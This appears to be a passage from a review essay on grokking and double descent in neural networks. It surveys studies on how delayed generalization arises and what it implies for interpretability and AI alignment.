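Test accuracy depends on how well the patterns that handle each example generalize. If the favored pattern handles an example, only that pattern counts. Otherwise, the model averages how well all the patterns that handle the example generalize. The next table applies this rule to invented numbers. The heuristic covers 60 percent of examples in the first case and 2 percent in the second. The slow pattern eventually covers 80 percent in the first case and 100 percent in the second.

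| Patterns learned so far | Double descent: training accuracy | Double descent: test accuracy | Grokking: training accuracy | Grokking: test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristic | 60% | 60% | 2% | 2% |
| Heuristic and memorization | 100% | 30% | 100% | 1% |
| All three | 100% | 86% | 100% | 100% |

A model with this many adjustable parameters can produce many different curves, so it isn't surprising that it can produce these two. Davies and colleagues also made the riskier prediction that grokking should occur as networks grow, because they claimed that making a network larger has similar effects to training it for longer.

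To test this, they trained two-layer transformers of many widths on division modulo 97. For a range of training times, networks just wide enough to fit the training problems failed on new ones, while wider networks solved them. As width increased, test loss fell, rose steeply around the width at which networks fit their training data, and then fell again. They also found a small double descent in the original grokking experiment. The network quickly learns that zero divided by anything is zero, which solves 96 of the 9,312 possible problems. As it memorizes the training set, its accuracy on the other test problems drops below chance.

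Power and colleagues had considered grokking distinct from double descent because it happens so far past the interpolation threshold. Weight decay is another difficulty for the hypothesis, because it can keep a network from learning slow patterns in double descent but speeds up generalization in grokking. Davies and colleagues speculate that it speeds up generalization by hindering memorization.

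### Evidence since 2023

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) explains grokking mainly through weight decay. A circuit is a part of a network that carries out some computation. Memorizing more examples takes larger weights, while a circuit that does the arithmetic needs weights of the same size however many examples there are. Above some critical dataset size, the general circuit needs smaller weights than memorization does, so weight decay favors it. A network that has grokked should therefore go back to memorizing if training continues on a dataset below that size. The paper confirmed this on many tasks, with test accuracy often falling to nearly zero.

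Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, extended this account to networks of different sizes. On addition modulo 113, wider networks could memorize more and needed less data to grok (about 3,000 examples at a width of 64 and 4,000 at a width of 32). When data is scarce, the smallest networks can't memorize the whole training set and instead learn part of the general rule. Medium-sized networks memorize the whole set and stop there, while large ones go on to generalize. Test accuracy therefore rises, falls and rises again as size increases. They predicted that the dip would disappear with more data and be more pronounced on a harder problem, $(a+b)^2$ instead of $a+b$, and the experiments showed both.

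*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* tested the idea of competing speeds more directly. It measured how long transformers took to learn modular division and how long they took to memorize an equal amount of random data. Small networks generalized without delay even when they had more than enough capacity to memorize the training set. Larger ones memorized much faster, and grokking began near the size at which they memorized the random data faster than they learned division. Across ten versions of the task, the sizes predicted this way had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the sizes at which grokking began, though the actual sizes were typically about a third smaller. This is good evidence that speed matters in grokking, but the study didn't test whether the same competition causes double descent.

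*Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that it does. The study separated each network's final layer from the earlier layers, which build an internal representation of the input. In grokking on arithmetic tasks, the representation improved steadily. Between 5 and 50 percent of its total improvement on test inputs came before test accuracy rose sharply, while the final layer was still adapting mainly to the training examples. In a case of double descent over training time, the representation got worse as test accuracy fell, and the wrong labels came to dominate updates to the final layer during the recovery. Both cases involve two processes running at different speeds, but the changes inside the network are quite different.

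Chou and colleagues also reexamined a reported case of grokking on handwritten digits. The original researchers had multiplied the starting weights by more than four and used only 1,000 of the 60,000 images. The delay in generalization disappeared under standard training. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* makes a similar complaint about grokking in general, which researchers have mostly found on small algorithmic datasets and which weakens as datasets grow.

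### Changes that training loss doesn't show

Grokking matters for safety even if it is unrelated to double descent. It shows that a network's behavior on new inputs can change completely while its training loss stays flat, so someone watching only the training loss would have no warning.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, looked inside a small transformer and worked out how it does modular addition. It converts numbers into rotations around a circle, like adding hours on a clock. This let them track the circuit for this general method separately from memorization. The network first memorized the training data, then gradually built the general circuit, and finally removed the memorized part, with test accuracy jumping suddenly at the end of this gradual process.

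*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) did the same for networks that learned other mathematical operations. One measure is the network's loss when it uses only the general circuit, and another tracks memorization. The first started to fall before test accuracy jumped. But according to the paper, measures of this kind may not work beyond the task they were designed for. Researchers also usually derive them from the finished circuit and then apply them to earlier stages of training, so they need to know what the network will learn, which a developer worried about an unknown goal doesn't. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, still describes grokking as the setting where researchers have demonstrated such measures most completely.

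### How far this carries over to language models

The closest parallel to the Anthropic result is the double descent that Morris and colleagues found in small language models as the dataset outgrew the models' capacity. They call the switch from memorizing to generalizing grokking, though it doesn't happen during a single training run. They explain it by limited capacity, while Jermyn found that the frequency of features mattered in the toy network. Morris and colleagues also found a way to distinguish memorizing from generalizing by comparing how well models complete training passages and unseen ones. With enough training data and no duplicates, models completed passages from their training data hardly more often than passages they had never seen, so a correct completion doesn't prove that a model memorized the passage.

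In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) looked for delayed generalization in OLMoE, an open language model with seven billion parameters that saw most of its data about once. They compared ten versions of the model saved during pretraining. They found delays for individual groups of training texts, where the loss leveled off and accuracy on related test questions rose only later, but no moment when the whole model began to generalize. After the loss leveled off, the model also began to process different texts in more similar ways.

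This is weaker evidence of grokking than it sounds. Li, Fan and Zhou grouped the test questions by when the model began to answer them consistently correctly, so accuracy in each group was bound to rise around that point. The model was also still reading new text, which could have improved its answers without any reorganization of what it had already learned. The practical warning holds, though, because related abilities were still changing after the loss on some of the training data had flattened.

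### The wider case for this research

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that alignment requires a theory of how training data shapes a network's internal structure and how that structure determines its behavior on new inputs. Most alignment methods work by changing the training data. But networks that do equally well on that data can differ internally, so testing alone can't show that a model is safe.

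They add that even data that fully specifies the intended behavior may not be enough. In singular learning theory, the Bayesian cost of a solution after $n$ examples is approximately

$$n\,\ell + \lambda \log n$$

where $\ell$ is its average loss and $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient, which is lower for simpler solutions. Suppose a misaligned solution has a loss 0.01 higher than the intended one but a coefficient lower by 10. It then has the lower cost until there are about 9,100 examples. This result is about Bayesian inference, and SGD may behave differently. In one experiment they cite, transformers did move from a simpler solution to a more complex one as training continued. The simpler solution was the general one and the later one was memorization, the reverse of grokking. Longer training therefore doesn't always lead toward the more general solution.

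Davies and colleagues made a similar case for a science of deep learning, but warned that it could also speed up the development of dangerous capabilities. They argued, tentatively, that people can probably build human-level AI without such a science but will probably need it to make that AI safe.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues discuss double descent only briefly in *You Are What You Eat*. They suggest that larger models could be easier to interpret, because extra capacity may let them learn simpler structures, as in double descent. This is Hubinger's inference from 2019, used here as a reason for hope, and it has the same gap. For interpretability, "simple" would have to mean that a person can follow the computation, which neither test error nor the smoothness of a function measures.
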